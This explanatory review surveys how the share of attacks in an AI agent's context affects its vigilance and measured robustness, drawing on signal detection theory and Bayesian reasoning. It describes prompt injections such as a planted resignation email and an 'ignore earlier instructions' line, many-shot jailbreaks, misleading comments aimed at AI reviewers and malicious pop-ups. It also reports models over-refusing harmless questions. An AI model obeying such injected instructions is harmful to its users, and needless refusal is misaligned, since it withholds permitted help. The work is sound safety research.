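# How the share of attacks in an AI agent's context affects its vigilance and its measured robustness

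## Attacks, attack shares and the measures of vigilance

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to search the web, read mail, edit files or run code. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Because an agent acts on what it reads, an outsider can try to steer it by writing something it will read. Developers therefore test agents for resistance to attacks, usually in settings where attacks are far more common than in ordinary use. Whether a model behaves the same way in both settings is an open question. Seeing many attacks might make it more suspicious, make it less resistant, or make no difference. The answer affects how well a test score indicates safety in ordinary use.

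### Agents, contexts and prompt injections

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the model receives the result and starts the next round.

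All of this material accumulates in the model's context, the text (and sometimes images) the model works from when it produces its next output. The context puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page into one sequence. Markers show where each part came from, but the model processes the whole sequence as a single text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where engineers can guarantee that the system never runs data as a command. Current language models enforce no such boundary between data and commands. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything that came before, so they may follow text that looks like an instruction, whoever wrote it.

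An attack is an input written to make a model act against its user or operator. Some attacks arrive in the user's request, for instance when a user asks for help with a crime that the operator forbids. A prompt injection is an attack placed in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Wang and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for malicious text in the user's prompt.

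OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own testing of its browser agent. The attacker sends the user an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats it as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

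Suppose the resignation email was the only planted one among fifty emails the agent read. Another agent could face the same email in an inbox of twenty-five planted emails and twenty-five honest ones. To test whether the other emails affect the agent's response, a researcher would keep the resignation email fixed, vary the rest of the inbox, and score only the response to the resignation email, which would then be the target attack.

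### Four different shares of attacks

"The share of attacks" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion about tests and ordinary use comes from switching between these meanings.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| In-context attack share | The fraction of items in one context that are attacks | The model reads the items |
| Test-set attack share | The fraction of cases in an evaluation that contain an attack | Not at all, if each case starts with a fresh context |
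| Share in training data | The fraction of training examples that contain an attack | Training changes the model's weights |
| Deployment attack rate | The fraction of real inputs or sessions that contain an attack | Only through what a given context holds, or through training |

The in-context share and the test-set share can differ widely. In a test of 100 inboxes with fifty emails each, if 90 of the inboxes hold one planted email, the test-set share is 90%, but the in-context share is never above 2%. If only five inboxes hold attacks, but each of those holds forty, the test-set share is 5% and the in-context share in each attacked inbox is 80%. The in-context share also depends on what counts as an item. A two-line injection at the foot of a long web page gives a share of 100% when counted by page, but a tiny share when counted by word.

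A model that starts each case afresh cannot react to the test-set share. The probability of each possible response depends on the model's weights, its context and the sampling settings. The weights stay fixed during a test, and if the evaluator clears the context between cases, the model receives the same text for a given case whether the other 99 cases are all attacks or all harmless. With the same sampling settings, the probabilities are therefore the same too. The standard interface to the Claude models, for example, is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A developer who wants the model to take earlier turns into account must send the whole conversation again with each request.

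There are exceptions, all of which carry information across the reset. An evaluator may put many cases into one context, in which case the test-set share becomes an in-context share. A model may be told in its system prompt that most of the material is hostile. Anthropic describes agents that keep notes in files outside the context and read them back after a reset. It also describes a related technique, compaction, in which the model summarises a full context and continues from the summary. An agent that had noted "several malicious emails this morning" would already be warned when it started on its next inbox. A model may also recognise a single case as a test from its wording or artificial setting, but that cue is part of the case and would be there even if every other case were harmless.

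The share of attacks in a model's training data affects its vigilance more slowly than the share in its context. OpenAI has built an automated attacker that searches for injections that work against its browser agent, and it trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that succeed against the current one. Training of this kind can make a model generally suspicious of instructions in emails, so that it behaves as if attacks were common even when its context gives no sign of any.

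The deployment attack rate is the hardest of the four to know. Work such as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies prevalence by looking for injections on the open web, but the rate a particular agent encounters depends on whose mail it reads and which sites it visits. If attacks are rare and scattered, nearly every real context has an in-context share of zero, and the few attacked contexts mostly contain a single attack.

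### Detections, false alarms and successful attacks

Four measures describe how well a model handles attacks. The detection rate, also called recall or the hit rate in other literatures, is the fraction of attacks that the model flags or recognises. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that the model treats as attacks. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are real attacks. The attack success rate is the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

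Of these measures, only precision has to change when the mix of attacks and harmless inputs changes but nothing else does. The detection rate and the attack success rate are calculated from attacks alone, and the false-alarm rate from harmless inputs alone, so adding more harmless cases to a test doesn't change them. Precision depends on both groups. A detector that catches 84% of attacks and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless inputs has a precision of 84% when half the inputs are attacks, but only about 10% when one in fifty is.

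Changing only the share of attacks is difficult. Harder attacks lower the detection rate, and harmless emails full of urgent requests raise the false-alarm rate, whatever the proportion of the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when 44 open models choose to act, considers estimates of how readily a model answers yes that are based on examples people have labelled yes or no. It concludes that these estimates do not carry over from one benchmark to another, because they depend on each benchmark's mix of examples. This is a good reason to keep the target attack fixed. If its detection rate changes when only the surrounding items vary, the model's behaviour has changed.

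The attack success rate is not simply one minus the detection rate. An agent can ignore a planted instruction without recognising it as hostile, perhaps because the instruction had nothing to do with the task, so a low success rate does not by itself show that the agent is vigilant. An agent can also remark that an email looks suspicious and then follow its instructions.

The attack success rate is also less reliable than the other three measures in other ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats every published success rate as an estimate that depends on a judge, which may be a person, a search for certain phrases, or another language model. Two studies with different judges can report different rates for the same behaviour. Some outcomes that an attacker wants also occur without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long contexts, measures this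 baseline by running its tasks without any attack. On a paper-review task, the model met the attacker's goal in 3% of runs with no injection and in every run under each of six kinds of injection. A 3% baseline hardly affects that result, but it would matter a good deal for an agent whose success rate under attack was 5%.

Vigilance is a model's readiness to treat an input as an attack, and measuring it requires both detections and false alarms. An assistant that refuses to act on any email has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Psychologists have met the same problem when studying people who watch for rare signals over long periods, and *Beyond detection rate* proposes addressing it with signal detection theory, which also uses both measures.

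### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, describes how a judge decides from noisy evidence whether something is present. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* lists baggage screening and the reading of medical images among the theory's applications.

The theory assumes that the judge reduces everything it notices about an input to one number, the strength of the evidence that the input is an attack. For an email, this number might reflect how far the text gives orders, whether it addresses an AI, and how little it has to do with the user's request. Harmless emails mostly score low and attacks mostly score high, but scores vary within each group. A manager's honest "forward this to finance today" looks a little like an injection, and a careful injection looks a lot like routine business. The scores of the two groups therefore form two overlapping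 bell curves when plotted.

The judge's discrimination, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of zero the curves coincide and the judge can only guess, while at a d' of 4 they barely overlap. The judge also needs a threshold (the technical term is "criterion"), a point on the evidence scale above which it calls the input an attack. Moving the threshold does not change d'. Lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

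Where should the threshold lie? An ideal judge compares two likelihoods: how probable evidence of this strength is if the email is an attack, and how probable it is if the email is harmless. It raises the alarm when the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a number β (beta), where

β = (odds against an attack) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If attacks are rare, or false alarms expensive, the evidence has to be stronger before an alarm pays. For two bell curves of equal width, with the evidence measured from the centre of the harmless curve, the likelihood ratio at a point x is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives Landy's formula:

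ideal threshold = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'.

The first term is the midpoint between the curves. The second is how far the ideal judge moves from that midpoint, upwards when β is above 1 and downwards when it is below 1.

Suppose a judge has d' = 2 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. When half the emails are attacks, the odds are even, so β is 1 and ln(β) is zero. The threshold is then at the midpoint, one standard deviation from each centre. The judge catches 84% of attacks and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless emails.

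If 2% of the emails are attacks, the odds against an attack are 49 to 1. ln(49) is about 3.89, and the threshold rises by half of that, 1.95 standard deviations. The judge's discrimination is unchanged, but it now catches about 17% of attacks and raises false alarms on 0.16% of harmless emails.

The new threshold catches 17% of attacks, down from 84%, but makes far fewer errors overall. Among 1,000 emails with 20 attacks, the old threshold would miss about 3 attacks and raise some 155 false alarms, for a total of about 159 errors. The new one would miss 16 or 17 attacks and raise one or two false alarms, for a total of about 18. That is only slightly fewer than the 20 errors that would result from never raising an alarm.

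Treating misses and false alarms as equally bad is unrealistic for an agent that can resign from its user's job. Landy makes the same observation about baggage screeners, for whom the rarity of bombs favors a high threshold but the harm from missing one favors a low threshold. An ideal judge therefore need not be lax when attacks are rare. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm and 2% of emails are attacks, the two factors in β cancel, so β is 1 and the ideal threshold returns to the midpoint, where the judge catches 84% of attacks and flags 16% of harmless emails.

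The attack share still matters when the stakes are high, because the odds and the costs are separate terms in the logarithm of the formula. If the cost ratio stays at 49 and the share rises to 50%, the ideal threshold drops another 1.95 standard deviations, and the judge then catches 99.8% of attacks but also flags 83% of harmless emails. The costs lower the thresholds for both shares by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change.

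That distance shrinks as discrimination improves, because the formula divides by d'. A judge with d' = 4 and equal costs catches 98% of attacks when the attack share is 50%, and 85% when it is 2%. If models behave even roughly like ideal judges, the share of attacks should matter most for attacks that are hard to tell from ordinary text, and very little for crude ones.

### From the ideal judge to language models

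Researchers can calculate the threshold and d' from the observed detection and false-alarm rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) does this for refusals in 13 models, counting a refused unsafe request as a detection and a refused safe request as a false alarm. Each rate is converted to its position on a standard bell curve, written z. Then d' is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the threshold, measured from the midpoint, is minus half the sum of the two z values. In the worked example, a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d' of 2 and a threshold of 0, while rates of 17% and 0.16% give the same d' and a threshold of 1.95.

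The calculation needs both rates. A test made up only of attacks gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate, so a detection rate of 84% could come from a judge that discriminates well or from one that flags 84% of everything it reads. Any claim that attack-filled contexts make a model more vigilant, or better at spotting attacks, therefore needs a test that also includes harmless items.

The assumption that the bell curves are equally wide is an idealisation. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested it on models' ability to separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones, a different task from spotting attacks, and found curves of unequal width in every model. The usual check is the slope of the line relating the two z-values as the threshold varies, which is 1 when the widths are equal. The measured slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, raising a judge's threshold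 by one standard deviation adds 0.4 to the d' computed from a single pair of rates, even though the judge has become no better at the task. Small changes in d' across attack shares may therefore reflect only a shift in threshold.

Real judges do not set the ideal threshold either. Landy cites evidence that people choose poorly when the share of cases containing what they are looking for is far from 50%. In later slides, *Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory* (2025), Landy adds that people do not combine the odds and the consequences of errors additively, as the formula requires.

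Language models also adjust too little or too much when told how common something is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. The odds differ by a factor of 16 between the two statements, so an ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln(16), or 2.77. Before the training that turns them into assistants, the models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The texts were not attacks, and the prompt stated the share, whereas an agent halfway through an inbox would have to infer it from the emails. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a model that responds to the attack share in the right direction will also respond by the right amount.

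There are three main views of how a test full of attacks differs from ordinary use. The first is that many attacks in a context lower the model's threshold for suspicion, so it is more suspicious under test than in use and the test overstates its safety. The second is that many attacks in a context weaken the model's resistance, so it gives in to a target attack that it would have resisted had that attack appeared alone. The third is that the model treats each input the same way in both settings, and the gap between test and use arises only because attacks are rare in use.

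## The case that many attacks in context make a model more suspicious

An agent that has found planted instructions in five of its last ten emails can infer that someone is either attacking the inbox or testing the agent. In both cases, the next odd email is more likely to be an attack than the same email would be when attacks are rare. If models reason this way, tests full of attacks overstate their safety.

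### The Bayesian argument

Bayes' rule determines how much more suspicious an ideal reasoner would become. Suppose an agent expects 1% of emails to be attacks, then reads ten emails and finds five attacks. How far its estimate should rise depends on how firmly it held the original one, which can be expressed as a number of imaginary emails already read. If the original estimate is equivalent to 100 emails, the agent starts with one attack in 100, and the new total is 6 in 110, or about 5.5%. If it is equivalent to only 10 emails, the agent starts with 0.1 attacks in 10, and the new total is 5.1 in 20, or 25.5%.

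Each agent then receives the same ambiguous email, whose wording is ten times as probable in an attack as in a harmless email (a likelihood ratio of 10). By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. For an agent that still expects 1%, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a 9% chance. The chance is 37% for the agent that now expects 5.5%, and 77% for the one that expects 25.5%. If agents check with their users whenever an attack is more likely than not, only the last one would check.

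Landy's formula turns these expectations into thresholds. For a judge with d' = 2 and equal costs for a miss and a false alarm, the results are:

| Situation | Expected attack share | Chance that the ambiguous email is an attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any emails | 1% | 9% | 10% | 0.05% |
| After 5 attacks in 10, prior worth 100 | 5.5% | 37% | 33% | 0.8% |
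| After 5 attacks in 10, prior worth 10 | 25.5% | 77% | 68% | 6% |

Detections and false alarms rise together because only the threshold has moved. An experiment that scored only attacks would show the rise in detections from 10% to 68% but not the rise in false alarms.

These figures may understate the case, because attacks probably cluster: an attacker who has found a way into an inbox can send several emails. A simple model has only two kinds of inbox, ordinary ones where 1% of emails are attacks and besieged ones where half are. Five attacks in ten emails are about ten million times as probable in a besieged inbox as in an ordinary one. Even if only one inbox in a million were besieged, an agent that saw five attacks in ten emails should be 91% sure that its inbox is besieged, and should expect 46% of further emails to be attacks. One attack in ten emails would instead be weak evidence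 for an ordinary inbox. An agent that reasons this way would switch abruptly between the two conclusions as the share of attacks rises, so a test with a moderate share might show no effect while a test with a high share shows a large one.

The argument depends on the model recognising the earlier attacks. If it notices only two of the five and takes the rest for harmless mail, the weaker prior rises to 10.5% instead of 25.5%. The effect should therefore be largest when a subtle attack follows crude ones, which are easy to recognise. Laubrock's results also make it doubtful that language models would update by the right amount.

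### Earlier refusals in the context

Early experimental support came from work on jailbreaks, which are attacks in the user's own request that try to get past a model's training to refuse. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two examples of a harmful request being refused ahead of the real request. They tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and GPT-4 on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests.

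Two refusals were often enough to reduce the attack success rate greatly. Against an attack that adds a string of characters optimised on other models, they cut the rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to zero on Llama-2. Against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, the rate fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When the attacker could optimise the string against the defended model itself, the average rate across the three open models fell from 65% to 40%.

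Wei and colleagues explain this with a calculation much like the one about the two inboxes. They treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one safe and one harmful, with the harmful one carrying a small weight λ. Each refusal in the context is more probable under the safe generator, by a factor of at least e^Δ, and so shifts weight towards it. To bring the expected harm to within ε of the safe generator's level, it is enough to have k refusals, where

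k ≥ [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)] / Δ.

Two refusals are enough if a refusal is 20 times as likely under the safe generator (so Δ is about 3) and λ and ε are both 1%.

The theory supports the suspicion view less than it first appears to, because it assumes that harmful requests are equally probable under both generators, so only the refusals have any effect. The experiments also suggest that the response to each request matters. When Wei and colleagues followed the harmful requests with compliant answers instead of refusals, ten examples raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87%, and putting two refusals before those examples lowered it only to 56%. Many attacks in context may therefore make a model more cautious only if the context also shows the attacks being refused.

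It is unclear whether the refusals also made the models turn away harmless requests. Wei and colleagues call their defence harmless because scores on two general benchmarks, GLUE and MT-Bench, hardly changed. But these benchmarks measure language understanding and general helpfulness, and neither was designed around harmless requests that look harmful, where false alarms would appear first.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give a reason to expect false alarms. They trained small open models on 256 refusals mixed with ordinary examples, then asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" When the refusals gave a stock apology and then a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the questions in one such set. When they gave the reason alone, it answered 71%. In both cases it complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Leaving out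 the stock apology also helped when Kim and Kim put the examples in the context instead of training on them. Some of the protection that Wei and colleagues measured may therefore have come with false alarms that their experiments could not detect.

Results on newer models are mixed. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that a few worked examples made safety prompts that assign the model a role 2.0% more effective on average, but made prompts that give it a safety task 6.6% less effective. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports a controlled test with mildly contentious questions, in which an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic significantly lowered compliance on five of nine current models but raised it on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5.

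Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found a much larger contrast in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. They had a language model conduct five-turn attack conversations with six other models in seven languages. The attack succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.6% of those in which the target model refused in its first answer. Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusal, which stays in the context for the rest of the conversation.

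However, the comparison is observational, and the models presumably refused the requests that were easiest to recognise as harmful. They might have resisted later versions of those requests just as well if someone had deleted the first refusal. The opening prompts differed a good deal in how easy they were to recognise. Models refused 49% of the prompts from a public benchmark, where attacks eventually succeeded in 45% of conversations, and 12% of those written by human testers, where attacks succeeded in 61%.

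The scoring rule also inflates the contrast, because a conversation counts as a success if any answer in it was unsafe. In 30.5% of conversations the first answer was already unsafe, which can hardly happen when a conversation opens with a refusal. The gap is still wide without these conversations. The published averages imply that about 40% of conversations opened with an answer that was neither a refusal nor unsafe, and that the attack later succeeded in roughly 55% of these. The difficulty of the request is therefore a more serious rival explanation than the scoring rule. Every conversation was an attack, so there is no false-alarm rate. A first refusal can also wear off. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had refused at first became much more likely to comply as a persistent user carried on.

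### Conspicuous and repeated attacks

If suspicion responds to evidence, a more obvious attack should also make a model more suspicious. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *InjecAgent*, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool returns a planted instruction to an agent. They ran each case twice, once with the instruction alone and once with a fixed line before it telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. To measure recognition, they counted outputs containing words such as "privacy" or "permission", which suggest that the agent has noticed a risk.

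Agents consistently showed more signs of recognizing the conspicuous version, but it was also the more successful attack on 19 of the 20 agents in the main results. With GPT-4 prompted to use tools, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 47%. Only Claude-2 became harder to attack, with the rate falling from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the extra line both strengthens the attack and alerts the agent to it. If so, the alert outweighed the added strength only in Claude-2, and the other agents could show more signs of recognition while resisting less.

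Counting keywords in attacked cases gives little evidence about false alarms. An agent that mentions privacy whenever it handles medical records would be scored as alert even if it hadn't noticed the attack. Each case also contained only one injection, so the experiment varied how conspicuous the attack was but not the number of attacks.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) comes closer to varying the share of attacks in context. The company sells security services, runs customers' scripts on its network, and uses language models to look for abusive ones. After finding a script padded with comments meant to mislead an AI reviewer, its researchers added varying amounts of misleading comments to 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive. They then asked seven unnamed models to judge the scripts, making 18,400 calls in total.

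Without added comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, detection fell to 53.3%, and when they made up more than a quarter, it rose to 99%. Cloudflare concludes that deceptive comments work in small amounts but reveal the attack in large ones. In an earlier round of 2,700 calls using short code snippets, heavy commenting also mostly backfired.

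These percentages are hard to interpret because file size also affects detection. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without comments. A fixed number of comments makes up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group with sparse comments probably contained more large files than the group with dense comments, and the models would often have missed those files anyway.

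Comparisons by number of comments are more reliable because they use the same scripts each time, but they show a less regular pattern. Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, a second cheaper model flagged 91% of scripts, and one flagship model's rate rose from 67% to 76%. A third cheaper model did worse with comments than without, almost regardless of how many there were. At the highest number of comments, some flagship models also returned garbled text or refusals, and Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its figures.

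All 100 scripts were malicious, so Cloudflare could not measure false alarms. The result also does not directly test the Bayesian argument, which requires attacks in one item to change the verdict on the next. A thousand misleading comments in a script are strong evidence about that script. In the terms of the worked example, they raised the likelihood ratio of the item under review but did not change the expected share of attacks.

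### Experiments that include harmless inputs

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured how often models raised false alarms by refusing harmless questions, while varying the amount of harmful material around the question. They gave models each question along with three, five or seven documents, some of which contained harmful instructions such as directions for making a bomb.

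Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions overall. Its refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful documents, and a single harmful document between two harmless ones doubled the rate. Going from three documents to seven in the same pattern added about 20–25% more refusals. A model that reacted only to the share of harmful documents would have refused equally often in both cases. The increase fits the worked example, in which seven harmful documents out of seven are stronger evidence than three out of three. With the weaker prior, the expected share would be 42% after seven and 24% after three. Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7% of harmless questions, so the effect is not general even among small models.

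This is the best evidence here that harmful surroundings make a model more likely to refuse, but it is evidence by analogy, because the documents contained harmful content and were not written to redirect an agent. The prompt also told the models to answer only from the documents, and a set of entirely harmful documents would rarely contain the answer to a harmless question. Maskey and colleagues told their judge, another language model, to count replies where the model was unwilling to answer, not unable, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a short reply.

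The most recent test on agents goes against the idea that models become suspicious on their own. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best offer among listings that included a scam, and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model sent helpful or malicious advice. Malicious advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 70%. The largest drop, 50 points, was in web navigation, where the agent received new bad advice at every move. Repeated bad advice did not make the agents wary enough to protect themselves, although they had little chance to learn from their mistakes because there were only four web tasks and each run ended at the first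 virus.

When asked, the models could tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious suggestions at −0.47 on average and the helpful ones at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues therefore moved the Bayesian reasoning outside the model. Their software prompts the model for such a rating without showing it the advisor's arguments, updates a trust score, and weighs the advised action against the one the agent would have chosen alone. This recovered 36.4 points under malicious advice but lost 17.2 points when the advice was good.

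The size of that loss follows from how trust is calculated. Trust starts at 0.5, while the agent's own choice has a weight equal to its estimated baseline success rate, about 0.7. One suggestion with the average helpful rating raises trust only to 0.57, and it takes four in a row to get past 0.7. Two of the three tasks consist of a single decision, so most good advice came before trust was high enough for the agent to follow it. Much of the protection must therefore have come from low initial trust, and comparatively little from learning that a particular advisor was hostile.

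Robinson and colleagues also tried warning the models that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. The warning recovered 18.1 points under malicious advice, half as many as the software did, but lowered scores by 15.6 points under good advice. Most of the warning's effect looks like a lower threshold for suspicion, since the models discounted good advice almost as much as bad.

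## The case that many attacks in context lower a model's resistance

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. If the context shows an assistant obeying one planted instruction after another, the most natural continuation is that it obeys the next one too. A test full of attacks would then make the agent look weaker than it is in ordinary use. More attacks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake, so the number of breaches can rise even if the agent is no more likely to fall for any given attack. This rise is easy to mistake for weakening resistance.

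### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known evidence is *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), which prompted models with up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly, followed by a new harmful request. The attack worked on the leading commercial models of the time, and its effectiveness followed a power law in the number of examples.

The power law concerns the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. With n examples in the context, the law is roughly

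−ln(p) = C × n^(−a),

where C sets the starting point and a sets how fast the examples work. With invented values of C = 4 and a = 0.5, p is 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B.

According to Schaeffer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, fine-tuning against the attack raised the number of examples an attacker needed but left the scaling law in place. In the invented case, training that doubled C to 8 would only force the attacker to use four times as many examples. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

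Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for such curves. They argue that a model learning from examples approximates a Bayesian reasoner, and their formula has separate terms for a behaviour's prior probability, before any examples, and for how efficiently the model learns from them. Safety training might lower the prior probability of harmful behaviour without slowing the learning, which would produce the pattern Schaeffer describes.

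The argument that attacks make a model more suspicious also rests on Bayes' rule, but in that argument the model infers from earlier attacks that attackers are present. Under a many-shot attack, it infers from earlier answers what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

Later models resist the plain version of the attack much better. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on eight models and measured an average success rate of 6.7%. It never succeeded on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its highest success rate was 23.5%, on a version of DeepSeek-R1. The zero success rates make many-shot jailbreaking a poor guide to what current models do in practice. They are still compatible with the power law, because a curve that starts low enough can stay near zero for any practical number of examples.

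The same experiments show that context can still weaken a model's resistance. Miao and colleagues tested what they call contextual priming, in which a mildly harmful answer earlier in the conversation makes the model more likely to give a more harmful one. Their two variants succeeded on 89.1% and 94.8% of requests on average. However, a request counted as a success if any of up to three conversations worked, and the method also rewords the request, so the earlier answer does not explain the whole difference from the baseline.

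Miao and colleagues suggest that long lists of explicit examples are more likely to trigger safety filters than one mild answer. If so, many conspicuous attacks can make a model more vigilant, while a single inconspicuous precedent lowers its resistance. Cloudflare's results on misleading comments also suggest this.

Context length alone can change how often an agent refuses, so an experiment that adds hundreds of attacks has to compare them with harmless text of equal length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added padding to agents' contexts and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, rising significantly in some models. Performance had dropped sharply by the time contexts reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models whose context windows hold more than a million.

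### The number and share of compliant examples

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) come closer to varying the share of attacks in context. They gave seven models that accept both text and images up to 12 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, then a new prohibited request. In a second experiment, they kept the number of examples at eight and replaced some of the harmful ones with benign ones, which kept the context roughly the same length. The table combines results from both experiments for text attacks on the two commercial models.

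| Examples before the request | Attack success rate, GPT-5.4 | Attack success rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 2 harmful, 6 benign | 12.2% | 16.5% |
| 4 harmful | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 4 harmful, 4 benign | 28.6% | 30.1% |
| 6 harmful, 2 benign | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| 8 harmful | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 harmful | 46.9% | 50.5% |

The attack success rate rose with the share of harmful examples in all seven models, but the number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share. Adding four benign examples to four harmful ones halves the share, but lowered the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 7.5 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Zhang, Mistry and colleagues spread the examples over several turns of a conversation with one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate still rose with both the number and the share of harmful examples.

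GPT-5.4 gave way often, while the older GPT-4.1 never did in Miao and colleagues' test, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues altered both the final request and the examples to make them more effective, so GPT-5.4 failed 10.8% of the time even with no examples. Their list of prohibited content also includes unauthorised legal and financial advice, while Miao and colleagues counted only answers that received the highest of five harm scores. The increase from 10.8% without examples to 46.9% with them is better evidence of the examples' effect than either rate alone.

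This is still evidence by analogy, because the harmful material was in the user's own input and included compliant answers, whereas a planted email arrives without an answer from the agent. All the final requests were prohibited, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate.

Even irrelevant examples can change a model's output. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, showed three Claude models five examples of an assistant thinking of a number, then asked each model to choose 20 dinner party guests. Some sets of numbers had unpleasant associations, such as codes used by extremists. Across 100 trials per condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose much the same guests whatever the numbers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more criminals and dictators after the unpleasant numbers, and a few of its lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Claude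 Opus 4.6 shifted the same way, but only a quarter to half as much.

Lucky numbers also moved Sonnet's choices towards darker figures, so the associations cannot be the only cause. When the examples contained nonsense words, Sonnet wrote more nonsense instead of doing the dinner party task in about 40% of trials, which is a very clear case of continuing a pattern. But that test involved no attack and no safety rule, and a model that imitates the format of five examples may still refuse to imitate a crime.

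### Pop-ups and poisoned passages

The most suggestive result for agents is in an appendix to *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). The researchers placed malicious pop-ups on the screens of agents carrying out computer tasks and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of steps with a pop-up in which the agent clicked it. When pop-ups appeared from the first step onwards, the rate was 93.3% for an agent built on GPT-4-Turbo that saw only screenshots, and 91.8% for an agent on the same model that also received labels and a text description of the screen.

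Zhang, Yu and Yang then delayed the pop-ups until after the seventh step, and the rates fell to 80.4% and 88.1%. They attributed the improvement to the attack-free history in the agent's memory. By the eighth step the agent has a pattern of sensible steps to continue, rather than the record of clicking on pop-ups that an agent attacked from the start soon builds up.

Other explanations fit equally well. After seven steps an agent is usually closer to finishing, and Zhang, Yu and Yang also observed that attacks tend to fail when the agent believes its task is done or can see an obvious next action. Tasks that end within seven steps also drop out of the delayed test, so the two conditions cover different tasks, and there were only 50 to begin with. It would be fairer to attack every agent at the eighth step and vary only whether pop-ups had appeared before it.

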